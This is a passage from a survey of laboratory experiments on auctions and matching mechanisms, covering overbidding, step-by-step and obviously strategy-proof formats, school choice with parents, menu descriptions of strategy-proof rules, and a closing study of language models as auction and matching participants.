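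Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, tested whether subjects in second-price auctions had recognised that honest bidding was their dominant strategy. They multiplied any loss a winner made by 0.1, 1 or 20, and told subjects whenever the multiplier changed. Honest bidders never lose money, so the change should not have affected subjects who knew their dominant strategy. Each subject played 60 paid auctions with values between 0 and 100 points. The table shows the average overbid.

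| Bidders per auction | Order of multipliers | Losses × 0.1 | Losses × 1 | Losses × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1, 20, 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 20, 1, 0.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Bidders adjusted their bids as soon as the multiplier changed, before they could have learned from losses under the new one. Losses were also rare. In the groups that started with ordinary losses, winners lost money in only about 5% of the first auctions, because the second-highest bid was usually below the highest value. Bidders therefore lost too little from overbidding to learn much from it, which may explain why overbidding persists for so many rounds in the laboratory.

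The heavy penalty reduced overbidding, but people did not learn from it why overbidding was a mistake. In the third row of the table, the average overbid fell from 4.0 to 2.3 when losses counted twentyfold, then rose to 4.6 when losses carried little penalty. Georganas and colleagues conclude that bidders sensibly weigh gains against losses, but overestimate how much a higher bid helps them win or underestimate what it will cost. A model in which people overbid because they enjoy winning fits the data about as well, but it predicts that they would also overbid in ascending auctions, which they rarely do.

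McGee and Levin (2019), in *How obvious is the dominant strategy in an English Auction?*, also changed the payoffs from mistakes in ascending auctions, but bidding barely responded. It responded strongly in second-price auctions, and they connect the difference to obvious dominance. Another explanation is that a bidder in an ascending auction can see exactly what she would lose by winning once the price has passed her value. Georganas and colleagues point out that even their overoptimistic bidder would bid honestly in this format, so the multiplier would have no mistakes to influence. Bidders behaved as if they knew their dominant strategy, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they recognised it as dominant.

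### Experience with another format

If ascending auctions teach people why it is best to bid their true values, people who have played them should bid more truthfully in second-price auctions. Harstad (2001), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders’ Experience with Pricing Rules*, found that subjects who had played ascending auctions bid closer to their values in later second-price auctions. He concluded that they had partly learned to consider prices one by one, but had mostly gained a crude awareness that overbidding loses money. He thought it too optimistic to say that they had learned to recognise the dominant strategy.

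Harstad also tested a sealed format in which bidders went down a list of prices and marked each as acceptable or not, and their highest acceptable price became their bid. Bidders judged one price at a time, much as in a clock auction, but they tended to underbid and their bids varied widely. Experience with the list also helped them less in later second-price auctions than experience with the ascending auction did. Yes-or-no questions alone therefore do not reproduce the ascending auction's advantage, which counts against an account based only on comparing neighbouring bids.

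### Several identical items

When bidders want more than one unit, their behaviour departs from theory in a different direction. Kagel and Levin (2009), in *Implementing efficient multi-object auction institutions*, compared the sealed Vickrey auction for several units with two versions of Ausubel's rising-price auction, only one of which showed bidders when rivals dropped out.

Bidding was closest to honest in the auction that showed bidders when rivals dropped out, although this auction has the weakest incentive guarantee of the three. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in the other two. When bidders can see dropouts, a rival might react to them in some strange way, so honesty is sure to be best only if the others are honest too. A designer who chose among the three by the strength of their guarantees would therefore have passed over the auction in which these subjects bid most honestly.

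None of the three is OSP for a bidder who wants several units, so OSP does not distinguish them. Kagel and Levin also ran a few single-item ascending auctions with hidden exits, using 13 subjects, and the results also suggested that visible exits are an important part of the format's advantage. Zhang suggests replaying sealed multi-unit bids on a clock, which would show whether comparing neighbouring bids helps here without live bidding.

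### One-time, experienced and advised bidders

Most of these subjects were students who played the same game 10 to 60 times in a row, so their later rounds are weak evidence about someone who sells one house or enters one spectrum auction in her career. The first round is the relevant one for her, and in that round the live clock clearly beat both the sealed bids and the replay. A seller whose customers bid only once could not rely on a replay, because it would come after that bid. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suggest letting people see the clock in practice rounds against computer opponents before they bid for real, but they did not test this.

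A replay is more useful to a seller with repeat customers. Kagel, Pevnitskaya and Ye note in *Survival Auctions* that a clock auction must bring all the bidders together for a fixed period, which limits its use outside the laboratory. With a replay, bidders can submit their bids at different times and watch the result later.

Long experience in the market may not be enough to teach people to bid their values either. Garratt, Walker and Wooders, in *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, ran second-price auctions with induced values for people who had traded on eBay many times. Unlike students, these traders were no more likely to overbid than to underbid, but they still tended not to bid their values. Professional bidders may do better, since they have more money at stake and can hire advisers. But they often have to estimate what an item is worth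 to them, while laboratory subjects with induced values are told.

In the main comparisons, Li's instructions did not mention dominant strategies or recommend a way to play, because subjects might have followed a recommendation just to please the experimenter. The Berlin study used the same instructions, with no worked examples or practice rounds. Both studies therefore measure how well people find the honest strategy unaided. The gap between the formats could be much smaller for bidders who receive good advice and trust it.

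## Laboratory evidence from allocation without prices

Much of the ascending auction's advantage in the laboratory came from watching a price rise. Procedures that allocate objects without money have no price to watch, so experiments on them can show whether simpler rules help in other ways. Experimenters again induce preferences through payments, so they can measure both whether subjects played honestly and whether the objects went where honest play would have sent them. The two measures often give different results.

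### Picking in turn or submitting a list

The 144 students in Li's auction experiment then played ten rounds of random priority in their groups of four. Each group divided four cash prizes of different amounts, drawn from the multiples of 25 cents between $0 and $1.25. Everyone saw all four prizes, and each subject learned her own priority score, a random number from 1 to 10. In half the groups, subjects submitted ranked lists and a computer assigned the prizes in order of priority score, highest first. In the other half, subjects picked in turn in the same order.

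Li reports that the allocation of prizes matched the one honest play would have produced in 93% of games in which subjects picked in turn, but in only 64% of games in which they submitted ranked lists. The gap is large for such an easy task, since an honest list only required putting four amounts of money in order. A wish to raise the group's total earnings cannot explain the gap, because the prizes added up to the same sum whoever got them.

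Submitting a list is not OSP, unlike picking in turn, because a subject who ranks honestly may end up with the third-best prize, while one who puts the second-best prize first may get that prize. According to Zhang, the most common error was swapping the top two prizes. The swap can't help a subject, though it may look sensible if she thinks she is wasting her first place on a prize she won't get. If both prizes are still available when the computer reaches her list, the swap gets her the second-best instead of the best. Otherwise it makes no difference.

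### Loss aversion or error

Some of the subjects who swapped may have done so deliberately. Li mentions two papers that attribute the gap to loss aversion instead of mistakes, by Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin (2022) and by Vincent Meisner and Jonas von Wangenheim (2023). Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and here people judge gains and losses against what they expected. A subject who ranks the best prize first has some hope of getting it and is disappointed if someone else does. She can avoid that disappointment by ranking the second-best prize first, because she then has no hope of getting the best one.

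A standard model of such preferences shows when the swap is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the best prize is still available when her turn comes, and d the difference in value between the top two prizes. The swap costs her p × d on average. It also spares her an average disappointment of Λ × p(1 − p) × d, where Λ (lambda) measures how much more a $1 shortfall hurts than a $1 surplus pleases. She therefore prefers the swap if

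> Λ > 1/(1 − p).

Whether she swaps depends on her chance of getting the best prize, not on the size of the prizes. If the others rank honestly, a subject with a priority score of 5 has about a 9% chance of getting the best prize in Li's game, so she swaps if Λ is above 1.1. With a score of 10, her chance is 86%, and she swaps only if Λ is above 7. A subject who picks in turn sees which prizes are left and can't hope for any others, so she takes the best one left however loss-averse she is. Loss aversion therefore predicts a gap between the two formats even if everyone understands the rules.

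The distinction matters to a designer because better explanations might correct a mistake but would not change the list of someone who is protecting herself from disappointment. Loss aversion and the mistaken belief that a first place on the list can be wasted both predict that subjects with low scores will swap more often, so checking for that pattern would not separate the two. A better test would remove the mechanism and offer a subject the two gambles directly, such as $1 for certain against a 9% chance of $1.25 and otherwise $1. A sufficiently loss-averse subject would still take the certain dollar, while someone who had only misunderstood the mechanism would take the gamble. It would also help to look at subjects who are sure of getting their first choice (p = 1), because loss aversion cannot justify misreporting in that case.

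### Choosing one object at a time

For general priorities, no stable matching mechanism is OSP, so a designer who wants stable matches cannot copy the serial dictatorship, but she can still ask for preferences one choice at a time. In a 2020 paper, Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov tested such a version of deferred acceptance with 288 students. Each student applied to one university at a time and learned whether it had rejected her before she applied to another. The straightforward strategy was to apply each time to the best university still open to her.

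This strategy is not dominant, whereas ranking honestly in the standard version is. Yet Zhang reports that more subjects followed this strategy than ranked honestly, and that stable outcomes became more frequent. The improvement persisted when subjects did not see the admission cutoffs. In Kagel and Levin's earlier multi-unit auctions, subjects had also played best in the format with the weakest incentive guarantee. In a 2019 paper, Flip Klijn, Joana Pais and Marc Vorsatz likewise found more honest play and more stability when deferred acceptance proceeded step by step. But when Federico Echenique, Alistair Wilson and Leeat Yariv ran it step by step, subjects often skipped potential partners, and only about half the outcomes were stable.

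Bó and Hakimov generalised the idea in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020). Each participant picks an object from a menu. If she can no longer have it, she picks again from a smaller menu, and she leaves with the last object she picked. For a broad class of strategy-proof rules, picking her favourite object from each menu is a participant's best strategy as long as the others do the same. For both serial dictatorship and top trading cycles, the experiment compared this format with submitted lists and with OSP versions. In the OSP version of top trading cycles, which exists only for some priorities, each object provisionally goes to the person with the highest priority for it, who then says whether it is her favourite.

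Zhang gives the rates of truthful play:

| Procedure | Submitted lists | Pick-an-object | OSP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, cyclic priorities | 35% | 55% | none exists |

Subjects did not always receive better objects when they played truthfully more often. In serial dictatorship, they received significantly better objects under pick-an-object than under lists, although the rate of truthful play was nearly the same and the difference was not statistically significant. The OSP version raised truthful play by 23 percentage points over pick-an-object, but subjects received no better objects. In top trading cycles, the OSP version raised truthful play by 10 points over pick-an-object, again without improving the objects subjects received.

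The likely reason is that many of the remaining mistakes under pick-an-object were harmless. Suppose a subject near the end of the order skips the most popular object on her first menu. Someone ahead of her would have taken it anyway, so she can still get the best object available to her on a later menu. In the OSP version, subjects pick in turn, so she never sees the popular object and cannot make this mistake. That version therefore shows more truthful play partly because it gives subjects fewer choices that do not affect what they receive.

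*Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2018) also found that more subjects played their dominant strategy under random priority than under top trading cycles with randomly assigned starting objects. The two procedures give honest participants the same chances, so any difference must come from behaviour. Subjects with either very high or very low levels of contingent reasoning generally played their dominant strategies, which suggests that a moderate level may lead to more mistakes than a very low one.

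### Stopping or continuing

An OSP version of an allocation rule usually differs from a list version both in being OSP and in unfolding step by step. To separate these two differences, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026), in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, tested two allocation rules in two formats each. The crawler is Sophie Bade's procedure for owners with single-peaked preferences over houses ordered by size. In the experiment, five subjects with such preferences each started with one of five objects arranged in a line. Subjects earned 2,250 yen (about $14) for their favourite object and 500 yen less for each place down their ranking.

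In the static formats, subjects submitted rankings. In the gradual crawler, a subject first chose whether to keep her object or ask for a neighbouring one. Two neighbours who asked for each other's objects swapped. After that, she only decided whether to stop or continue in the same direction. In gradual top trading cycles, she could first pick any object. If it went to someone else, she chose between the nearest available objects on either side.

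Only the gradual crawler is OSP. In each format, 50 students played 20 rounds in randomly re-formed groups. All four formats used the same 20 sets of preferences, chosen so that honest play would always produce the same allocation. In the table, efficiency is the group's total score for the objects received, as a share of its score under honest play.

| Format | Efficiency | Honest first choice | Honest throughout |
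|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual crawler (OSP) | 93% | 94% | 63% |
| Static crawler | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Gradual top trading cycles | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Static top trading cycles | 86% | 69% | 66% |

The gradual format helped the crawler but hurt top trading cycles, so taking a procedure step by step is not enough. Chernulich and colleagues also use this result to challenge Bó and Hakimov's explanation of their own experiment. Bó and Hakimov had attributed most of the improvement in deferred acceptance to feedback, because applicants who tried something clever saw it fail and could correct themselves. Both gradual formats here told subjects when the object they had chosen went to someone else, yet the gradual crawler was the most efficient format and gradual top trading cycles the least. Nagel and Saitto's count does not explain the results either, since it gives both gradual formats a score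 of 5 and both static ones a score of 15.

In the gradual crawler, every honest choice is safe whatever happens next, which fits Li's theory. But subjects also have fewer options, at most three at the start and two afterwards. An honest first choice in the crawler only required picking the right direction, while in top trading cycles it required naming the favourite of five objects. Comparing first choices therefore favours the crawler, and efficiency is the fairer measure.

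Subjects played honestly throughout most often in static top trading cycles, though only slightly more often than in the gradual crawler. Static subjects could submit only the 16 rankings consistent with the line, while subjects in the gradual crawler could make a mistake at every step. But many of those mistakes did little harm, since a subject who sets off towards her favourite and stops one object too soon still gets something better than she started with.

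The crawler's advantage appeared only from the fourth round, so the results do not show that it helps people who take part once. Live price clocks, by contrast, had helped from the first round. Each format had only two sessions, and the crawler's lead over static top trading cycles is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities within a session.

### Dividing a fixed total

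Brown and colleagues found no benefit from an OSP procedure when two people divided 20 units of a good. Each person had an ideal share and earned 20 points minus the distance between that share and the one they received. The goal was to divide the good by the uniform rule, which gives each person 10 units if both want at least 10 or both want at most 10. Otherwise, the person whose ideal share is closer to 10 gets their ideal share, and the other gets the rest. With ideals of 17 and 5, for example, the shares are 15 and 5.

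The 160 subjects played 12 rounds in changing pairs and could see both ideals. They used one of four formats. In the direct format, both reported their ideals at the same time. In the sequential format, the second person saw the first's report before making her own. The OSP format was the step-by-step procedure described earlier for dividing tutoring hours. The live-feedback format was like the direct one, except that each person could see the other's current report and the resulting shares while both could still change their reports. Only the final reports counted.

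| Format | Subjects | Intended division reached | Honest play | Best reply to what the partner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52 | 49% | 35% | 71% |
| Sequential | 38 | 54% | 35% (first), 37% (second) | 61% (first), 86% (second) |
| OSP | 46 | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Live feedback | 24 | 74% | 50% | 88% |

Subjects in the OSP format made the dominant choice in 68% of their individual decisions, more often than in any other format. But a whole sequence of correct decisions was less common, and pairs reached the intended division about as often as with direct reports. The small difference in the table is not statistically significant.

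In the direct format, many inaccurate reports still produce the intended division. If the ideals are 3 and 4, each person should get 10, and 55% of all possible pairs of reports lead to that division. Pairs of participants reached it 79% of the time, although only 24% of reports were honest. With ideals of 13 and 3, the intended shares are 13 and 7, and only 3.4% of possible pairs of reports produce them. Even then, if the first person reports 13, the second can report anything from 0 to 7 without changing the result.

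In the OSP format, by contrast, both people have to ask to move in the right direction and let their shares shift three times, and the first person must then stop at 13. One wrong decision by either changes the division. Subjects had most trouble with their first decision and with stopping in time. Although the OSP format made the honest choice easier to recognise, pairs with these ideals reached the intended division 24% of the time, compared with 42% in the direct format.

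Live feedback worked in two ways. Subjects could choose a good reply to the report on the screen, and tentative reports usually resembled the final ones. Subjects also saw their partner's report change, and in 73% of cases the honest report was the only one that was a best reply to every report they had seen. In the sequential format, the second person saw a single fixed report, and the honest report was the only best reply to it in just 13% of cases. She usually chose a best reply but was no more honest than subjects in the direct format, because several dishonest reports would have served her equally well.

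The result for live feedback comes from only 24 subjects. The OSP sessions took place in June 2021 and the others in October 2017, so the two groups of students may have differed in other ways. Subjects also knew their partner's ideal, which made it easier to guess a good reply without being honest.

### Parents choosing schools

Most school choice experiments use students as subjects, and their results for deferred acceptance vary widely, with the share of honest lists ranging from 16% to more than 90%. For *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England, and 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places at seven schools. Each person submitted only one list and earned between £55 for their first choice and £2 for their last. They saw how many people had priority over them at each school and how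 many had it as their first choice.

The parents used either deferred acceptance or one of two rules that are not strategy-proof but aim to place students at schools higher on their lists. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance runs the ordinary procedure, finalizes the places at schools that rejected nobody, removes those schools and their students, and repeats the process with the rest. The rank-minimizing mechanism ignores priorities and assigns students to schools that are, on average, as high on their lists as possible. Neither has obvious manipulations in Troyan and Morrill's sense, so a designer might hope that participants would still report their preferences honestly.

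| Result for parents | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest lists | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Lies that changed the liar's own result | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| Lies that improved it | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Average position of assigned school on true list | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| The same, if everyone had been honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
| Parents with a stronger claim to a place at a school they preferred | 14% | 29% | 51% |

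Parents did not submit honest lists significantly more often under the strategy-proof mechanism. Students were about as honest as the parents under deferred acceptance, with 26% submitting honest lists when paid the same amounts as the parents and 18% when paid half as much. Misunderstanding of the basic procedure does not seem to be the main reason for dishonest lists, since 88% of the parents passed a quiz on how their mechanism worked.

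Freer and colleagues then counted only consequential lies, meaning false lists that changed the person's own payment, given everyone else's lists. Deferred acceptance did much better than the other two rules on this measure. About one in six of the parents who lied under it changed their own payment, compared with nearly four in ten under the efficiency-adjusted rule and six in ten under the rank-minimizing one. All the consequential lies under the first two rules did harm, as did most of those under the third.

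Under any strategy-proof rule, one common lie is harmless. Suppose a student would get school B with an honest list, and she moves a school that would have rejected her from above B to below it. She still gets B. If she got a school she truly preferred to B, she would gain by lying. If she got one she truly liked less, that school would also be below B on the false list, so a student whose true preferences matched the false list would gain by submitting the first student's honest list. Strategy-proofness rules out both. The rank-minimizing mechanism is not strategy-proof. It weighs students' list positions against each other, so moving even an unattainable school can change her assignment.

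Parents and students often moved schools down their lists because the schools seemed out of reach. This could be loss aversion or a mistaken belief that ranking such a school first wasted the top spot on the list. But some subjects had such high priority at their favourite school that they were certain of a place if they ranked it first. Under deferred acceptance, 16 of the 48 students in this position ranked another school first, compared with 1 of the 24 parents. Loss aversion cannot explain these lies, because these subjects did not risk disappointment by telling the truth. The parents' other lies fit either explanation.

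Outcomes under deferred acceptance stayed close to what honest lists would have produced, even though three-quarters of the parents lied. The rank-minimizing mechanism fell much further short of its results under honest lists, but it still placed people higher on their lists on average than the other two mechanisms did. A designer who cares mainly about average placement might therefore prefer it, if she can accept that half the participants preferred another school that either admitted someone with a weaker claim or had an empty place.

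The efficiency-adjusted rule lost most of its advantage. Its average placement was not significantly better than that of ordinary deferred acceptance, and parents were twice as likely to have a justified complaint about priorities under it. It might do better with more honest participants. When Freer and colleagues simulated replacing submitted lists with honest ones, the share of markets in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse rose from 3% with the observed lists to 72% when 90% of the lists were honest. In a 2024 experiment by Claudia Cerrone and her colleagues, 67% of students were honest under versions of this rule and 44% under ordinary deferred acceptance. Those students played 20 rounds in small groups with full information, but they did not become more honest with practice, so repetition probably does not explain the difference.

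Surprisingly, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to submit honest lists. Higher scorers still ended up at slightly better schools under deferred acceptance, but they tended to end up at worse ones under the efficiency-adjusted rule. The strength of that last pattern depended on how Freer and colleagues measured ability.

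## Laboratory evidence on explaining the same rules differently

Most of the Colchester parents submitted false lists even though they had passed a quiz on the procedure, so knowing how a mechanism works may not be enough for people to see why honesty is their best strategy. An organiser might therefore keep the rules and change only the explanation. She could still achieve the same outcomes, and participants would not have to act repeatedly, as they do in step-by-step mechanisms.

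### Menu descriptions

A participant's menu is the set of results she could get by changing her own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each participant the result on her menu that her report ranks highest. If honesty is always best, an honest report must get her the best result on the menu, because otherwise she could get a better one by lying. Conversely, if the mechanism always picks the result on the menu that her report ranks highest, no false report can do better than an honest one.

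Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, turned this result into a way of explaining mechanisms. A menu description first explains how the other participants' reports determine a participant's menu, and then that she gets whatever she ranks highest on it. The argument for honesty takes one sentence, because her report cannot change the menu and an honest report gets her the best result on it.

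| Mechanism | Usual description | Menu description |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. | Your price is the highest bid that anyone else makes. If you bid more than that, you win and pay that price. |
| Median vote among three people | The middle vote wins. | You can get either of the other two votes or anything between them. Whichever of these is closest to your vote wins. |

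A menu description makes the mechanism look like a choice from a fixed list, and such a choice meets even SOSP. No OSP mechanism implements deferred acceptance for general priorities, but an organiser can still describe it to students this way if each student gets a description written from her own point of view.

Every strategy-proof mechanism has a menu description, though it may be clumsy. For a school match, the organiser could run the usual procedure once for each school, each time pretending that the student had listed only that school, note which schools admit her, and give her the one she likes best. Gonczarowski and colleagues doubt that many people would find this description clear or convincing, so they looked for shorter ones.

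### Votes and bids

In February 2022, they tested the two menu descriptions in the table on 200 Americans recruited online. Each participant voted in ten elections with two randomly generated votes, then bid in ten auctions against four randomly generated bids. Participants read a randomly chosen description in each part and received no strategic advice. In the table, a bid counts as honest if it was within 10 cents of the bidder's value.

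| Result | Voting, usual description | Voting, menu description | Auction, usual description | Auction, menu description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes or bids | 70% | 80% | 37% | 34% |
| Participants honest in all ten rounds | 26% | 52% | 13% | 10% |
| Average earnings | $2.83 | $3.00 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

The menu description clearly improved voting, although the difference in earnings may be due to chance. But it was harder to follow, as only 68 of the 100 people who read it answered every comprehension question about voting correctly on the first attempt, compared with 88 of those who read the usual description. Those 68 voted honestly 87% of the time, while the 88 did so only 70% of the time, about as often as people who made mistakes with the usual description. Understanding the menu description therefore seems to have helped people see that honesty was best, though the 68 may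 also have been quicker thinkers than the 88.

More people also quit while reading the voting instructions with the menu description (11 versus 5), which could have made the remaining group look better than it was. Even if the six extra people had stayed and never voted honestly, the group's rate of honest voting would still have been about 75%.

In the auction, the menu description did not help and may have confused people. On the comprehension questions, 18 people who read the menu description thought the winner paid her own bid, compared with 8 who read the usual description. Gonczarowski and colleagues had hoped to dispel this misunderstanding. They suggest the two auction descriptions may be too similar, since they give almost the same information in a different order. The two voting descriptions, they say, find the winner in different ways. They also think many people treat an auction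 as haggling, where a buyer's offer affects the price.

### Finding the menu in a matching procedure

The usual description of serial dictatorship is already a menu description, because each participant gets her favourite of what the people ahead of her have left.

For top trading cycles, Gonczarowski and colleagues only had to change the order of the steps. In their version, Ann waits while the others trade, until no more cycles can form without her. Following the pointing from owner to owner, starting at any remaining house, must then lead to Ann, because otherwise the path would loop back on itself and form a cycle without her. Any house she points to therefore completes a cycle and becomes hers, so the remaining houses are her menu. Everyone ends up with the same house as usual, because the order in which cycles trade does not affect the result.

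Finding a menu description of deferred acceptance took more work. In the one by Gonczarowski and colleagues, the organiser first runs the procedure without Ann, with schools making offers to students instead of students applying to schools. Ann is then offered a place at every school that ranks her above the student it was matched with, and she goes to the one she likes best.

The description would be wrong if students applied to schools in the first step. Suppose there are two schools with one place each. School X ranks Carol first, then Ann, then Bob. School Y ranks Bob first, then Ann, then Carol. Bob prefers X and Carol prefers Y. If Bob and Carol apply, each gets their favourite, and both schools would rather have Ann, so the description would put both on her menu. But if Ann applied to X, it would drop Bob, who would apply to Y. Y would then drop Carol, who would apply to X, and X would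 drop Ann. Y would also end up dropping her if she applied there first, so neither school is on her menu. If the schools make offers instead, X gets Carol and Y gets Bob. Neither school prefers Ann, so the description correctly gives her an empty menu.

Gonczarowski and colleagues also prove that no small change to the usual description of deferred acceptance can reveal a student's menu. The usual description goes down each student's list once, from the top, and a reader only has to remember which student each school is holding. If a description also went through each list once from the top, produced the whole match, and showed a student her menu before using her list, the reader would have to remember almost everyone's full list. With 1,000 students and 1,000 schools, that is roughly 1,000 times as much to remember.

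An organiser therefore has to choose which property to make clear. The menu description shows why honesty is best, but it covers one student at a time, so it is hard to see that the schools will never be overfilled. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that this may affect how much participants trust a menu description. The usual description makes it clear that the schools will never be overfilled, but does not make clear why honesty is best.

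### Learning the procedure without learning why honesty is best

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of deferred acceptance in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*. They separately measured whether people could carry out the procedure, understood that it was strategy-proof, and ranked honestly. Their 542 subjects were Cornell students and Americans recruited online. Each subject competed with three computer players for four prizes worth different amounts to her. She saw everyone's priorities for the prizes but not the computer players' rankings.

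Subjects read one of five explanations and practised with it. Everyone then played the same ten rounds of deferred acceptance and took an 18-question test on strategy-proofness. In one question, subjects had to say whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible might sometimes have to rank her most valuable prize second.

| Explanation | Average score on the strategy-proofness test | Honest lists |
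|---|---|---|
| The usual procedure, in full | 56% | 56% |
| Menu description, with the full procedure for finding the menu | 58% | 50% |
| Menu principle only, without saying how to find the menu | 71% | 59% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness in plain words | 62% | 53% |
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |

After practice, 76% of those who studied the usual version worked out a whole match correctly at the first attempt, even though the match took ten applications. But they scored no better on strategy-proofness than people who knew almost nothing about the mechanism. More than half of them answered all five questions about how to earn the most incorrectly, as if they needed to strategise.

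The full menu description did no better. Only 44% of its readers worked out a match correctly at the first attempt, and readers seem to have missed the short argument for honesty among the details. Readers did best on the test when the explanation gave only the principle that other people's lists determine a set of prizes and you get the prize in that set that you ranked highest. This group had practised on questions similar to those in the test, which may have raised its scores. But the group that read the textbook definition practised on nearly the same questions and scored nine points lower.

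Subjects' better understanding led to only slightly better play. Those who read the menu principle submitted honest lists 11 percentage points more often than those who knew almost nothing, but only 3 points more often than those who learned the usual procedure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The menu group improved with practice, by an average of 1.6 points per round, while most other groups showed no clear trend.

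The test scores may explain why the gain was small. Subjects who scored below about 75% submitted honest lists 46% of the time, however close they came to that score, while those above it did so 83% of the time. The menu principle brought 43% of its readers above this threshold, compared with 5% of those who knew almost nothing. Even if better understanding caused the whole 36-point difference, bringing an extra 38% of people above the threshold would raise the average rate of honest lists by only about 14 points. Understanding may not have caused all of the difference, because people who are good at such tests may also play better for other reasons. Subjects also took the test after the ten rounds, so they may have based some answers on how they had played.

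Subjects with the highest priority for their most valuable prize still failed to rank it first 34% of the time, compared with 40% over all rounds. Loss aversion cannot explain these false lists, because these subjects were sure to get the prize if they ranked it first. Much of the misreporting in this experiment therefore looks like error.

Explaining the menu principle raised understanding more among the Cornell students than among the online participants, and more among people who did well on reasoning questions. It might therefore widen the gap between strong and weak strategists that strategy-proofness is meant to close. The session for the menu principle also typically lasted 40 minutes, including practice questions with detailed feedback, which few school districts could ask of every parent.

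### Top trading cycles and direct advice

Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2025), in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, tested a similar explanation of top trading cycles. It emphasised that a participant gets the available position she ranked highest in her report, and that only other people's reports determine which positions are available to her. An optional appendix explained how to find those positions. The explanation increased honest reporting, especially among numerate subjects. The result fits the deferred acceptance results, where the menu principle worked better without the procedure. Katuščák and Kittsteiner measured only what subjects did, so their experiment cannot show whether the gain came from understanding.

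An organiser can also skip the explanation and simply advise people to report truthfully. Gonczarowski and colleagues review several experiments that do this in auctions and matching, and report that the advice generally makes people more truthful but does not eliminate false reports. False reports also persist outside the laboratory, for example in an Israeli graduate match where some applicants misreported despite clear instructions.

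Subjects in advice experiments may simply obey the experimenter. Takehito Masuda and colleagues tried to reduce this effect in a 2022 experiment on second-price auctions by telling bidders that the advice might not be true and that they were free to ignore it. Obedience could be enough for an organiser whose advice is correct, but people who obey without understanding would also follow bad advice, such as the mistaken assurance once given to American medical graduates. Advice can also rest on authority alone. The American medical match used to introduce a video about its algorithm by mentioning that the research behind it had won a Nobel prize.

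A hint can make people more honest without recommending honesty. In a 2024 auction experiment by Shigehiro Serizawa and colleagues, subjects were much more honest after a quiz that asked how they could earn the most. Pablo Guillen and Róbert Veszteg found in 2021 that people submitted fewer honest lists when they had to write them in reverse order, which doesn't change the incentives. Some people who rank honestly in the usual format may therefore do so out of a habit of putting their favourite first, rather than because they believe honesty is best.

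### Language models as participants

Language models can now bid or submit rankings on people's behalf, and researchers have begun testing whether simpler rules and explanations also help the models. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) studied GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They chose these older models because they could follow the tasks but still made enough errors for an improvement to show.

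In second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49, the models bid $2.67 too little on average, whereas people tend to bid too much. The average shortfall fell to about $0.50 in an ascending auction where bidders could not see others drop out. Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed-bid format and changed only the text accompanying the rules. They did the same for deferred acceptance with four students and four schools.

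| Added or changed text | Auction: average distance between bid and value | Deferred acceptance: pairs of schools in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | about $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Lays out what happens in each case | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| States why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| Menu description | $3.55 | not tested |
| Asks what the others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| Asks what the others expect you to do | $3.87 | 9.1% |
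| Asks the model to plan for one rejection | not tested | 7.8% |
| Asks the model to plan for two rejections | not tested | 5.1% |

The safety statement for the auction explained that a bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what she pays, and the one for deferred acceptance explained that a rejection only moves a student on to her next choice. These statements come close to giving the answer but do not tell the model what to submit. Prompting models to plan ahead or think about rivals mostly made their play worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models that had not recognised honesty as the best strategy used the extra reasoning to look for clever alternatives. The planning prompts mainly hurt GPT-4o and Gemma and hardly affected the other two models.

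The evidence for the two helpful auction prompts is weaker than it appears in the table. Neither improvement is statistically significant in a stricter test that treats each model as a single observation, which leaves only four observations. The increase under the menu description could be due to chance.

The models also wrote a short plan before each bid. Most often they planned to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, so it followed much the same strategy under all three payment rules. The plans were also a poor guide to which prompt improved the bids. The safety statement improved them, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. A prompt asking for the worst case of each bid raised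 the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43% but hardly changed the bids.

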